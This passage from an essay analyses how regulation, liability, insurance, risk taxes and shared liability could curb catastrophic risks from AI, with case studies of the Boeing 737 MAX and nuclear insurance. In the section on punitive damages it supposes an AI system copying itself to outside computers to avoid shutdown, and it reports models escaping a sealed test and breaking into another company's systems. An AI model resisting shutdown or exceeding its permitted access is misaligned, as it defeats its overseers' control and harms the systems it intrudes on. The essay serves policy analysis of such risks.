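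This objection defeats the unlimited version but not the case for waiting. The losses from delay are already part of the inequality *πH > b*, because *b* includes everything people would have gained. If preventing a famine made the crop worth 20 in the first period instead of 10, it should go on sale immediately. The length of the delay also matters. If the crop would earn 10 in each of three periods, and neither the research nor any damage would come until the third, waiting would still be worth 9, but deploying now would be worth 14.

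Delay and extinction both cause permanent losses, but a one-year delay loses only one year's benefits, whereas extinction ends every later benefit as well. If extinction is counted as a loss of $600 trillion, Posner's figure, then a 1 in 10,000 chance of it is an expected loss of $60 billion. A one-year delay for research that was certain to reveal the danger would then be worthwhile for any technology whose benefits that year were below $60 billion. If the research had only a one in ten chance of detecting the danger, the limit would fall to $6 billion.

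Weak versions of the precautionary principle avoid paralysis but give little guidance. The Rio Declaration rejects lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for inaction, but it doesn't specify how much to spend or when to stop. American environmental law is more specific about timing. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve, and courts have insisted that they do so before making the commitment. The agency does not then have to choose the safer option. A rule that delays a dangerous technology also needs a reason to expect that research will reveal the danger, and a point at which the delay ends if it does not.

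## What regulators do not know, and why liability is kept alongside rules

Writing a good safety rule takes detailed knowledge, and the regulated firm usually has more of it than the regulator. The engineers who run a chemical plant know which valve sticks and which alarm the night shift ignores. An inspector can demand records but must first work out which ones to ask for. A firm that expects to pay for the damage from a leak has a reason to fix the valve even if no regulator tells it to.

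Rules also tend to treat different firms alike. In Shavell's restaurant example, a $2,000 sprinkler system cuts the chance of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%, so it prevents $3,000 of expected harm. For a restaurant in a stone building, though, sprinklers might cut the chance only from 1% to 0.5%. They would prevent $500 of expected harm, so a rule that covered every restaurant would waste $1,500 there. A court applying negligence could ask whether sprinklers made sense in that building. A regulator could exempt stone buildings, but each further exemption takes more research to write and more time to check.

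A list of required precautions is also never complete. Shavell gives the example of a restaurant that hangs paper decorations too close to hot halogen lamps. New York City's fire code lists hundreds of precautions and covers decorations near open flames, but apparently not near lamps. If the decorations caught fire, a court could still find the restaurant negligent, because negligence covers any precaution that would have been worth its cost. The same test applies to a precaution nobody had invented when the regulator wrote the code.

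### The cost of checking

Courts can look at such details because they examine so few restaurants. In the earlier comparison, checking for sprinklers costs an average of $5 per restaurant under negligence and $500 if an inspector visits every one. Random inspections are much cheaper. If the fine for having no sprinklers is $100,000, the same as the damages for a fire, inspecting 2% of restaurants is enough to make the $2,000 system worth buying. That costs an average of $10 per restaurant, still twice as much as under negligence.

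Shavell shows that negligence keeps this advantage in general, as long as injurers can pay and the largest possible penalty is the same under both systems. Leaving out sprinklers raises a restaurant's chance of having a fire and facing a court from 1% to 4%. Restaurants install sprinklers because of that 4% chance, and the courts then investigate only the 1% that burn anyway. Inspectors have to keep visiting 2% of restaurants even if all of them comply.

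The difference matters more when checking is expensive. Inspecting every restaurant is worthwhile only if a visit costs less than $1,000, and inspecting at random only if a visit costs less than $50,000. A negligence rule is worthwhile if an investigation costs less than $100,000.

Regulators' expertise alone does not overturn this argument because, as Shavell points out, an expert agency could publish its standards and leave the courts to enforce them after accidents. The case for inspecting in advance has to rest on something else, such as injurers' inability to pay. For example, a restaurant with only $10,000 in assets would face expected damages of $400 if it left out sprinklers, so it would not spend $2,000 on them. A regulator could make it install them by inspecting one restaurant in five and fining violators $10,000. The inspections would cost $100 per restaurant, which is less than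 the sprinklers' net benefit of $1,000.

A negligence rule saves money because courts examine a firm's care only after an accident. If a single accident is intolerable, that saving is small compared with the harm that inspection might prevent. In the trillion-dollar example, where the firm has $50 billion and an even chance of escaping a suit, the average cost to society is $478 million under liability and $125 million with efficient care. Inspection that secured efficient care would therefore be worth up to $353 million. If each inspection cost $1 million, the regulator could inspect about 350 firms to find the one dangerous firm, and the benefit would still exceed the cost.

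Requiring firms to report near misses may preserve part of Shavell's saving, since a regulator could then concentrate on the firms that had them. This works only if small failures usually come before large ones and firms report the small ones honestly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Relying on the firm's better knowledge also creates a problem for regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft as safe, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes.

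The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces both crashes to a chain of errors involving new flight-control software called MCAS. Boeing added MCAS because the plane's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. The software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on one sensor at a time to measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots could not recover.

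People at Boeing knew of the danger years earlier. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2015, one of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The committee found no evidence that any of these representatives told the FAA about the test result. Boeing delivered the plane with MCAS still dependent on one sensor.

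Boeing also had commercial reasons to play down the software. It was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the expense of training pilots in simulators. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification work and more training, so Boeing staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about the redesign agreed to remove mentions of MCAS from the pilots' manual.

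The FAA had few people who could have discovered all this independently. Its Boeing office had 47 staff, who dealt with 1,500 Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*). By 2016, the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work, including the plans that covered MCAS (Fierce Sensors, *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*). The agency at first kept the review of MCAS for itself but handed final approval to Boeing late in the process, according to Insurance Journal (2020). It also relied on Boeing to identify significant changes from earlier models, and Boeing did not list MCAS among them.

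The House committee called the result regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the industry it was supposed to control. It described cases where FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the Boeing representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but investigators elsewhere reached similar conclusions. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2021) found that the delegation system did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the plane could fly again.

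The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The failure therefore lay partly in the rules, which did not deal adequately with new technology in an old design. For example, the rules did not require Boeing to disclose the 2012 simulator result, and the House committee argued that they should have. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations in 2021, but two were still open in mid-2026, including one to update the rule on changed designs.

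The courts would not necessarily have done better alone. Boeing was a large company with a great deal to lose, and it was already exposed to lawsuits when it designed the plane, but it still did not connect MCAS to a second sensor. Liability gave Boeing a reason to act on what its employees knew, but the employees who knew did not necessarily make the decisions, and the people who made them were under pressure to meet a schedule.

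The case also shows how easily a warning can get lost. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same plane had the same fault. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the control that MCAS was moving. The captain logged several warnings after landing but did not mention this step, so the next crew did not know about it.

Some delegation is probably unavoidable, since 47 people cannot redo the work of 1,500. The regulator can still test whether the delegated work is reliable. From September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing alternated weeks carrying out the final checks on finished planes. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the two were reaching similar findings, and that in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing take over these checks for all its 737 MAX and 787 planes. But these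 are routine checks against an approved design, so they would not have revealed that the design itself was dangerous. Finding such dangers is the harder task with any new technology. *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (Focal News) reports that the inspector general has since opened another audit of the FAA's oversight.

### When firms cannot predict the court

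If regulators miss so much, liability can back up their rules. Shavell recommended using both rules and liability because some firms cannot pay for the harm they cause and some are never sued. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give a different reason, which applies even if every firm can pay and every victim sues. Under negligence, a firm has to choose its level of care before it knows how much a court will require.

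Let *R(x)* be the chance, in the firm's view, that a court will demand more care than *x*. The firm then chooses *x* to minimise

*x + p(x)h · R(x)*,

which is its spending on care plus the expected harm multiplied by the chance of having to pay for it. Another dollar of care saves the firm money in two ways. It makes an accident less likely, which Kolstad and colleagues call the injury effect. It also makes a court less likely to find the firm negligent if an accident happens, which they call the liability effect. In symbols, the two savings are

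*−p′(x)h · R(x)* and *p(x)h · r(x)*,

where *r(x)* is how fast the chance of being found negligent falls with each dollar. The firm keeps adding care until the two savings together equal one dollar.

The only social benefit of a firm's care is the full value of the accidents it prevents. The firm's own gain from preventing accidents, the injury effect, is smaller because the firm might not have to pay for them. Care also makes the firm less likely to be held liable if an accident does happen. This liability effect benefits the firm but not society. The firm therefore takes the right amount of care only if the shortfall in the injury effect happens to equal the liability effect.

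Shavell's formula for the probability of an accident, *p(x) = e^(−0.1x)*, where *x* is spending on care, can illustrate this. If an accident would do about $220,000 of harm, the ideal spending on care is $100, which leaves an expected harm of $10. The table assumes that the firm considers every demand in a given range equally likely.

| What the firm thinks the court will demand | Care the firm takes | Chance of accident compared with ideal care |
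|---|---|---|
| Exactly $100 | $100 | The same |
| $95 to $105 | $102 | 21% lower |
| $60 to $140 | $96 | 48% higher |
| $20 to $180 | $95 | 68% higher |
| $20 to $100 | $87 | 3.5 times as high |

A firm that spends $100 on safety and expects a court to require between $95 and $105 has an even chance of being found negligent, so the injury effect of spending another dollar is 50 cents. That dollar also cuts the chance of being found negligent by ten percentage points, a liability effect worth $1 when the expected harm is $10. The firm saves $1.50 by spending $1, so it spends more than it should. If it expects the court to require between $60 and $140, the injury effect is still 50 cents, but the liability effect is only 12.5 cents. Another dollar then saves the firm 62.5 cents, so it cuts back.

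In general, firms take too much care when they are slightly unsure of the legal standard and too little when they are very unsure. They also take too little care if they expect courts to be lenient, as in the last row, or if extra care is expensive. Kolstad and colleagues cite car accidents as an example of a clear standard and genetic engineering, which was then new, as an example of an unclear one.

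A regulator can correct the shortfall by setting a minimum level of care. If the firm expects a demand between $60 and $140, a minimum of $90 leads it to take the ideal $100 of care. The firm now expects a demand between $90 and $140, so at $100 it has an 80% chance of being found negligent. The injury effect rises to 80 cents and the liability effect to 20 cents, for a total of one dollar. A minimum of $100 would push the firm beyond the ideal. Kolstad and colleagues prove that the best minimum is generally below the ideal, a result they call startling. They also find that a minimum makes matters worse when firms were already taking too much care.

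In this example, the $90 minimum is lower than the $96 the firm was already spending, so it can work only by changing what the firm expects courts to demand. The firm has to reason that, because courts can no longer demand less than $90, every higher demand has become more likely. But it might instead think that a court that would have demanded $70 will now demand $90. The chance of a demand above $96 would then be the same as before, the minimum would have no effect, and the regulator would have to require the full $100. Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on firms reasoning in the first way, but they offer no evidence about how firms actually think.

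The result also fails when a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes. The trillion-dollar firm has assets worth only 5% of the harm it could do, so both effects shrink to a twentieth of their usual size. If the required minimum were $10 million below the ideal of $115 million, the firm would generally do no more than the minimum, and the disaster would be 2.7 times as likely as with ideal care. For such a firm, the regulator has to set the minimum at the ideal. Kolstad and colleagues similarly suggest that in the extreme case where no suit could succeed, rules might have to work alone, for example when a harm is so new that nobody knows whom it will affect but people suspect it could be catastrophic.

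### Should obeying the rule excuse the firm?

In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that fear of lawsuits discourages useful activity because courts make mistakes. They also work out when complying with a safety standard should excuse a firm from liability.

Suppose a vaccine is worth $100 million to society but would earn its maker only $5 million. There is a 2% chance that it will do $1 billion of harm, and no extra precaution would reduce that chance. The maker has therefore done nothing wrong, but if the harm occurred, there is a 30% chance that a court would mistakenly find it negligent. Its expected damages are $6 million, more than it would earn, so it abandons the vaccine. Society loses $80 million, which is the vaccine's value minus the expected harm of $20 million. If a regulator could examine the vaccine beforehand and protect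 the maker from suits, the maker would go ahead.

The argument depends on the gap between $100 million and $5 million. Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that if firms captured the whole social benefit of what they do, strict liability alone would produce the best result, even if courts made mistakes about negligence. They assume that the government cannot subsidise the vaccine. The argument also requires regulators, who make mistakes too, to be good enough at telling safe firms from unsafe ones.

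How far the protection should go depends on what happens when the regulator approves a firm that should have taken more care. Suppose such a firm's vaccine has a 6% chance of doing the $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is then $60 million, so even the unsafe vaccine is worth having, and compliance should end liability completely. If the harm would be $3 billion, the expected harm is $180 million, more than the vaccine is worth. Compliance should then reduce damages but not end them, because a small threat of damages discourages unsafe firms more than safe ones. In general, compliance should be a complete defence only if

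*b ≥ p_U h*,

where *b* is the social value of the activity and *p_U* is the chance of harm from an unsafe firm that takes no precautions. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that vaccines may pass this test but that airline maintenance does not, since nobody benefits enough from a badly maintained plane.

American law does not follow this test. The Supreme Court decided in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that federal approval blocks certain suits over medical devices, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* it allowed suits over drugs. It based the distinction on jurisdiction rather than on the value of the products. Disputes over federal and state AI law raise a similar question about when one set of rules should displace the other.

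Shavell argues that complying with regulations should not excuse a firm from liability. If the fire code does not tell restaurants to remove oily rags from their closets, he thinks the regulator probably never considered this precaution, rather than deciding, as people sometimes argue, that it was unnecessary. He thinks the regulator was right not to consider it, because courts can control most precautions more cheaply. If compliance excused firms, nobody would control those precautions. Schwartzstein and Shleifer avoid this objection by assuming that there is only one precaution, which the regulator and the court both consider. That may be roughly true of a warning label on a drug, but it was not true of the 737 MAX, where the regulator did not understand the software that mattered most.

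Nobody knows what courts will demand of a new technology, as in Kolstad and colleagues' model, and the technology's social value may be far greater than its maker's profit, as in Schwartzstein and Shleifer's. But both models assume that firms can pay the damages, and that assumption fails if the harm is catastrophic.

The test for a complete defence is also very hard to pass when the harm would be catastrophic. If a product is worth $1 billion to society and could do $1 trillion of harm, compliance should end liability only if the chance of disaster from an unsafe firm is below 1 in 1,000. With Posner's figure of $600 trillion for human extinction, the chance would have to be below 1 in 600,000. A regulator facing a new technology will rarely have enough evidence to show that the chance is that low.

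Liability for catastrophes is also less likely than liability for vaccines to deter useful activity. The trillion-dollar firm expects to pay only $10 million in damages on average for the disaster it might cause, so even very erratic courts could not add much to its costs.

Once a strict rule is in place, liability matters mainly for smaller accidents that a firm can pay for, and for precautions the regulator did not think of. Some of those precautions, like a second sensor or a better alarm, may also make a catastrophe less likely. This favours strict rules set in advance for the catastrophic risk, with no general exemption from liability for firms that follow them. A narrower exemption could make sense for a particular product if independent tests have shown it to be safe and its maker would otherwise abandon it.

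## Making firms feel the cost before the harm

A firm takes too little care against a harm it could not pay for, and higher damages do not help once the harm exceeds everything the firm owns. Economists and lawyers have proposed other ways to give such a firm a reason to be careful. Some proposals would require the firm to show in advance that it or an insurer could pay for the harm. Others would charge the firm for creating a risk, whether or not harm follows, or make its competitors pay what it cannot.

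### Requiring assets or insurance

In 2005, Shavell compared two conditions a state can impose on anyone who wants to carry on a dangerous activity: owning a minimum amount of assets, or having liability insurance.

In Shavell's example of moderate care, spending 3 on care cuts the chance of an accident from 15% to 10%, and an accident does 100 of harm. Care would save an injurer who owns only 30 an average of 1.5 in damages, which is less than it costs, so the injurer takes none. If the state allows the activity only for injurers who own more than 60, care saves each of them more than 3 and they all take it, so the state doesn't have to require assets equal to the full harm. But the rule also excludes everyone poorer, including an injurer who owns 30 and would gain 40 from an activity that, done carefully, costs society only 13 (3 for care and 10 in expected harm).

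Compulsory insurance would let this injurer take part. An insurer that can observe care will charge 10 for full cover if the injurer takes care and 15 if it doesn't, so the injurer will spend 3 on care to save 5 on the premium. If the insurer cannot observe care, nobody takes any, and the premium is 15. A deductible doesn't help, because the injurer has only 30 to lose. Shavell concluded that compulsory insurance works well if insurers can observe care, and that an asset requirement may be better if they cannot.

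The choice also depends on whether the injurer controls the size of an accident or its probability. Trout notes that later work favours insurance when the injurer controls the size. An insurer that must cover the whole harm charges less when the potential harm is smaller, so even a firm with few assets has a reason to limit it.

Neither requirement can cover a $1 trillion disaster. Requiring that much in assets would exclude almost every company in the world, so it would amount to a ban. Firms couldn't buy that much insurance either, since Trout puts the commercial market's limit at about $20 billion. Suppose the firm with $50 billion had to carry $20 billion of insurance, its insurer could observe its care perfectly, and victims were certain to sue. By the earlier formula, the firm would behave as if the disaster would cost $70 billion. The disaster would then be 14 times as likely as it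 should be, compared with 20 times if the firm had no insurance.

Catastrophe bonds could add some money. Investors earn high interest but lose what they put in if a defined disaster happens. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this protection is expensive because the full sum has to sit in a trust from the start. Such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. Investors would also need an estimate of the chance of an AI disaster before they would buy.

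### When insurers prevent accidents

An insurer might also make its customers safer. An article from the Institute for Law & AI, whose author works for an AI insurer, argues that insurers have commercial reasons to do so. For example, lower risks allow lower premiums, which attract customers, and every accident prevented after a policy is sold saves the insurer money. But insurance also creates moral hazard.

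Some of the best evidence that insurers can reduce harm comes from petrol stations, whose underground tanks can leak into groundwater. American law requires tank owners to show that they can pay for a cleanup. Many states set up public funds to meet this requirement, usually charging a flat fee whatever the tank's condition. Michigan ended its fund in the mid-1990s, and owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared Michigan with neighbouring Illinois, which kept its fund, and found that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years.

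This study compared two kinds of cover, so it shows the value of charging according to risk rather than of insurance as such. Insurers also had an easy task, because they could find out a tank's age and construction, and tanks leak often enough for insurers to learn which ones are dangerous.

Cyber insurance has a worse record. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff examined it in 2025 for lessons about AI. They concluded, according to Allen (2026) in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their customers' security. The insurers set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance the criminals.

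Insurers could have refused to pay claims from customers who had misdescribed their security, but the think tank FDD (2026) reports that they have not done so, because they feared losing business or losing in court. Insurers also had little data. The Institute for Law & AI notes that companies generally did not have to report incidents such as ransomware attacks, and most kept quiet to protect their reputations.

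AI is more like cybersecurity than like fuel tanks, because a company can change the model it uses, or what it lets the model do, in an afternoon. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so past claims soon become a poor guide to future ones. They suggest that insurers test the systems directly instead. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) suggests that checking matters. In its model, organisations that insure against AI failures have less reason to keep staff who could do the work without AI. In one scenario, this effect is about 11 times smaller if the insurer audits its customers fully than if it charges a whole class of customers the same price without checking.

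Trout's 2025 article tries to explain this mixed record. An insurer can improve on liability alone only if something was already distorting the firm's decisions, such as limited assets, a race with competitors or overconfidence. The insurer's efforts to reduce risk must also outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates. Trout expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, and less when a firm's own customers are the likely victims, because customers who notice the danger will stop buying.

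Trout thinks developers of the most advanced AI systems fit this description, but that the market would not produce the right kind of insurance on its own. He proposes making them insure against catastrophes only, preferably through one specialised insurer that they would own together. The law would bar them from relying on a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the parent would still bear the risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, although he says it did not fund this research. His framework identifies where insurers could help but does not estimate by how much.

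### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

The nearest precedent for Trout's proposal is American nuclear power. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 after private insurers made clear they would not cover nuclear plants at any price the utilities could pay. It has since extended the Act repeatedly, most recently to 2065.

Under the Act, private insurance pays roughly the first $500 million of claims from an accident. All the country's reactor operators then share a second layer of claims, whichever of them caused the accident. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues put this layer at about $13 billion. An inflation adjustment in 2023 raised the most that operators could owe to about $166 million per reactor, including a 5% surcharge, or nearly $16 billion for about 95 reactors. Operators can pay their share in yearly instalments.

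The operators' liability ends there. If claims exceed both layers, Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but it has not set any money aside. In return for the cap, operators give up most of their legal defences after a major accident, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The operators' insurance also covers suppliers and others whom victims might sue, so the operators in effect bear the whole liability.

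This is a good way to make sure that victims of a moderately large accident receive money, but it does much less to reward care. An operator that causes a $10 billion accident pays the same second-layer charge per reactor as its most careful competitor. The government's fees for its own guarantee had the same weakness. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that officials calculated them by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so better training or maintenance did not lower the operator's fee.

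The history also suggests that requiring operators to share the cost of an accident did little by itself. Congress added the second layer in 1975, giving every operator a financial interest in the others' safety. But Trout points out that operators did not set up an effective system to police one another until after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. That plant already had liability insurance from a pool of commercial insurers.

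After the accident, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them. They also created a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which accepts only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections in setting premiums. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which a utility ignored the institute's warnings. The institute shared them with the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which led to the removal of the utility's two top executives.

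That warning mattered partly because the commission could revoke the utility's licence. Trout accepts that government regulation was an important check, and the commission became stricter after Three Mile Island. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the later improvement came from the mutual insurer.

### What happened after Fukushima

Japan had chosen a different arrangement before the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

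| | United States now | Japan in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the operator's liability | The two layers together, about $16 billion | None |
| Cover arranged for each site | About $500 million | ¥120 billion, then about $1.5 billion |
| Other operators' share | Fixed in advance, up to about $166 million per reactor | None until a new law after the accident |
| Beyond that | Congress decides | The operator owes everything |

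The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, over 80 times the cover it had arranged. It could not have paid this alone, so the government set up a public body to advance the money, which TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators are repaying over many years. The government also took control of TEPCO in 2012.

At 150 yen to the dollar, ¥10 trillion is about $67 billion, roughly four times what the two American layers would provide. Victims of an equally costly American accident would have to rely on Congress for most of their compensation. The Japanese victims received their money because the state decided after the disaster to advance it. Unlimited liability did not protect them, since TEPCO could lose no more than it owned.

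In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout recommends a version of the nuclear system for AI, with compulsory insurance and capped liability that falls only on developers. He argues that a cap makes little difference if it is well above what developers could pay, because bankruptcy limits their liability anyway. He also thinks raising the cap far beyond $200 billion would probably not make them more careful. That depends on how much further spending would reduce the risk. In the trillion-dollar example, a firm that expected to pay $200 billion would still be five times as likely to cause the disaster as it should be.

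Allen notes that the system is hard to copy for AI. American reactors stand at known sites under a single regulator, and an accident at one is easy to recognise. A fault in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, so the law would have to define which losses belong to the same catastrophe before anyone could know which layer should pay.

### Making competitors pay the rest

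Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes extending the idea behind the second nuclear layer to AI. If an AI company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other leading AI companies would have to pay the rest. A formula would set their shares according to how risky each company was. Friedman models this on the state associations that make insurers pay the claims of a competitor that fails.

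He hopes that companies would then watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards. To limit moral hazard, the others would normally pay only after the responsible company had used up its own money. He allows that it might sometimes be better to keep that company in business, for instance if it were close to an important advance in safety.

Suppose each of five companies has $50 billion and could cause a $1 trillion disaster. Even if it were certain to be sued, a company acting alone would be 20 times as likely to cause one as it should be. Friedman's rule does not change its direct incentive, because it loses its $50 billion either way. The improvement has to come from the other four, which now stand to lose $200 billion between them. If they could observe its precautions perfectly and make it act in the interest of all five, it would behave as if the harm were $250 billion,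 and the disaster would still be four times as likely as it should be.

That would be a large improvement, but it depends on competitors seeing one another's most closely guarded work. Each would also be tempted to leave the cost of checking to the others. The nuclear operators' inaction between 1975 and 1979 suggests that this temptation is a serious problem even among firms that do not compete as AI companies do.

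Friedman suggests basing each company's share on factors such as its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. These are easy to measure but mostly reflect size, so a large company that improved its precautions would owe as much as before. The same was true of nuclear operators when their fees depended only on power output.

The pool would also be too small for some catastrophes. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The five companies' combined $250 billion would cover less than 2% of that.

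### Taxing the risk

A tax on risk avoids the problem of ability to pay, because a firm pays for the expected harm rather than the actual harm. In the trillion-dollar example, efficient care costs $115 million and leaves a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster. A tax equal to the expected harm would be $10 million, which the firm could easily pay. If it spent $23 million less on care, the chance of disaster would rise tenfold and the tax would rise to $100 million, so it chooses efficient care even though it could never pay for the disaster.

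Shavell compared taxes with liability in 2011. A firm cannot escape a tax by going bankrupt or by avoiding a lawsuit. But officials can base a tax only on what they can observe beforehand, and a firm's risk depends on far more than that. Shavell therefore favoured using liability as far as it works and a tax to make up the shortfall.

For a catastrophe, the shortfall is nearly all of the harm, so most of the firm's incentive to take care has to come from the tax. The tax provides that incentive only if it falls when the firm becomes safer. A flat tax on computing power might discourage firms from training large models, but it would give them no reason to train those models more carefully.

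### Damages for a warning

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that when a smaller accident reveals a catastrophic risk, courts could make the firm responsible pay damages for that risk. Suppose an AI system copies itself to outside computers to avoid being shut down and does $20 million of damage before engineers stop it. A court might find that by releasing the system, its developer had also taken a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Under Weil's proposal, the developer would pay the $20 million plus punitive damages for that risk, because nobody could sue after the larger disaster.

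If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, human extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, more than 100 times Posner's figure. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be an expected loss of $80 billion.

The size of the award depends heavily on who estimates the chance. An estimate of one in 10 million gives an expected loss of $8 billion, while one in 100,000 gives $800 billion. A judge or jury would have to choose between such estimates, usually with help from experts hired by each side. They would at least have the details of a real incident, which physicists assessing the Brookhaven collider did not.

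The proposal also depends on a smaller accident happening before the catastrophe. If there is only a one in ten chance that the developer causes such an accident and is successfully sued for it, the award has to be ten times as large, or $800 billion. The table shows the consequences for a company with $50 billion.

| Chance of a smaller accident and a successful suit | Punitive damages needed | Company's average payment |
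|---|---|---|
| Certain | $80 billion | $50 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $800 billion | $5 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $8 trillion | $500 million |

Even if a warning were certain, the company could pay only five-eighths of the expected loss. If warnings were rare, it would pay less than 1%. Weil's method works much better for smaller risks. If the expected loss from a possible disaster were $1 billion and the company had a one in ten chance of facing a suit over a smaller accident, the damages in that suit would need to be $10 billion, which the company could pay in full.

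A warning incident might also cause too little damage to support a lawsuit. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Allen reports that the models touched no customer data. Such an incident may reveal a lot about future dangers while causing very little harm for a court to consider.

Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil recognises this danger and would impose higher punitive damages when the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. A court would then also have to estimate how much those precautions would have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

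American law would need to change too. Courts would have to drop their usual requirement of outrageous conduct for punitive damages, and they have no precedent for basing such damages on a disaster that did not happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout objects that the awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. He also doubts that developers would learn clearly from the awards what to fix, and suspects that some developers would rather spend money on lawyers than on safety.

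### Government as the last insurer

Trout would require developers to pay the government a fee before each large training run, based on the expected harm from disasters too large for private insurers to cover. He compares the fee to a tax. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey.

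The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays more for answers that are more common than respondents predicted. In theory, people who expect most others to be honest earn the most by being honest themselves. Developers could still gain by understating the danger, so Trout suggests leaving out each developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Each developer would then be tempted to exaggerate the danger to raise its competitors' fees. He relies on independent experts outnumbering the developers, and on heavy fines for collusion.

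Even if the survey made every expert answer honestly, their answers could still be wrong. Experts may share mistaken assumptions about a disaster that has never happened, and the method rewards answers that others share. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

If the experts agreed on a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the fee would be $80 billion for a single training run. A developer that could not pay could not lawfully train the model. Under Weil's punitive damages, it could go ahead and hope that no warning came. Trout also proposes spending the revenue on safety research, with the government adding more money to projects that many developers support. He recognises that none of the revenue could compensate anyone after extinction, so in that case the fee could work only by changing what developers do.

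### Insurers retreat from AI

Insurers are reducing their exposure to AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American policies, issued exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Allen reports that more than 60 insurers have applied to use AI exclusions and that state commissioners have approved over 80% of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover merely because someone alleged that it used AI.

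Many older policies neither include nor exclude AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that AIUC found more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI lies in such policies, though some people in the industry call AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. Specialist insurers cover AI explicitly, but only up to $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million.

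Insurers worry most about many customers claiming at once. They can cover house fires because only a few houses burn each year. If 10,000 companies rely on the same AI model, one fault could affect them all. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and identified a group of threats that fall entirely outside conventional private insurance.

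A large company that loses its insurance cover has more reason to prevent accidents, because it has to pay for them itself. A small one may carry on uninsured and go bankrupt if something goes wrong. The exclusions therefore weaken safety most among the firms that compulsory insurance is supposed to control.

Allen's paper, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published in September 2026, makes four proposals:

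- The government would collect reports of AI incidents in a shared database, with voluntary reporting for ordinary incidents and compulsory reporting for severe ones in areas such as healthcare.
- Federal and state officials would agree on how broad AI exclusions should be, and insurers would have to state whether each policy covers AI.
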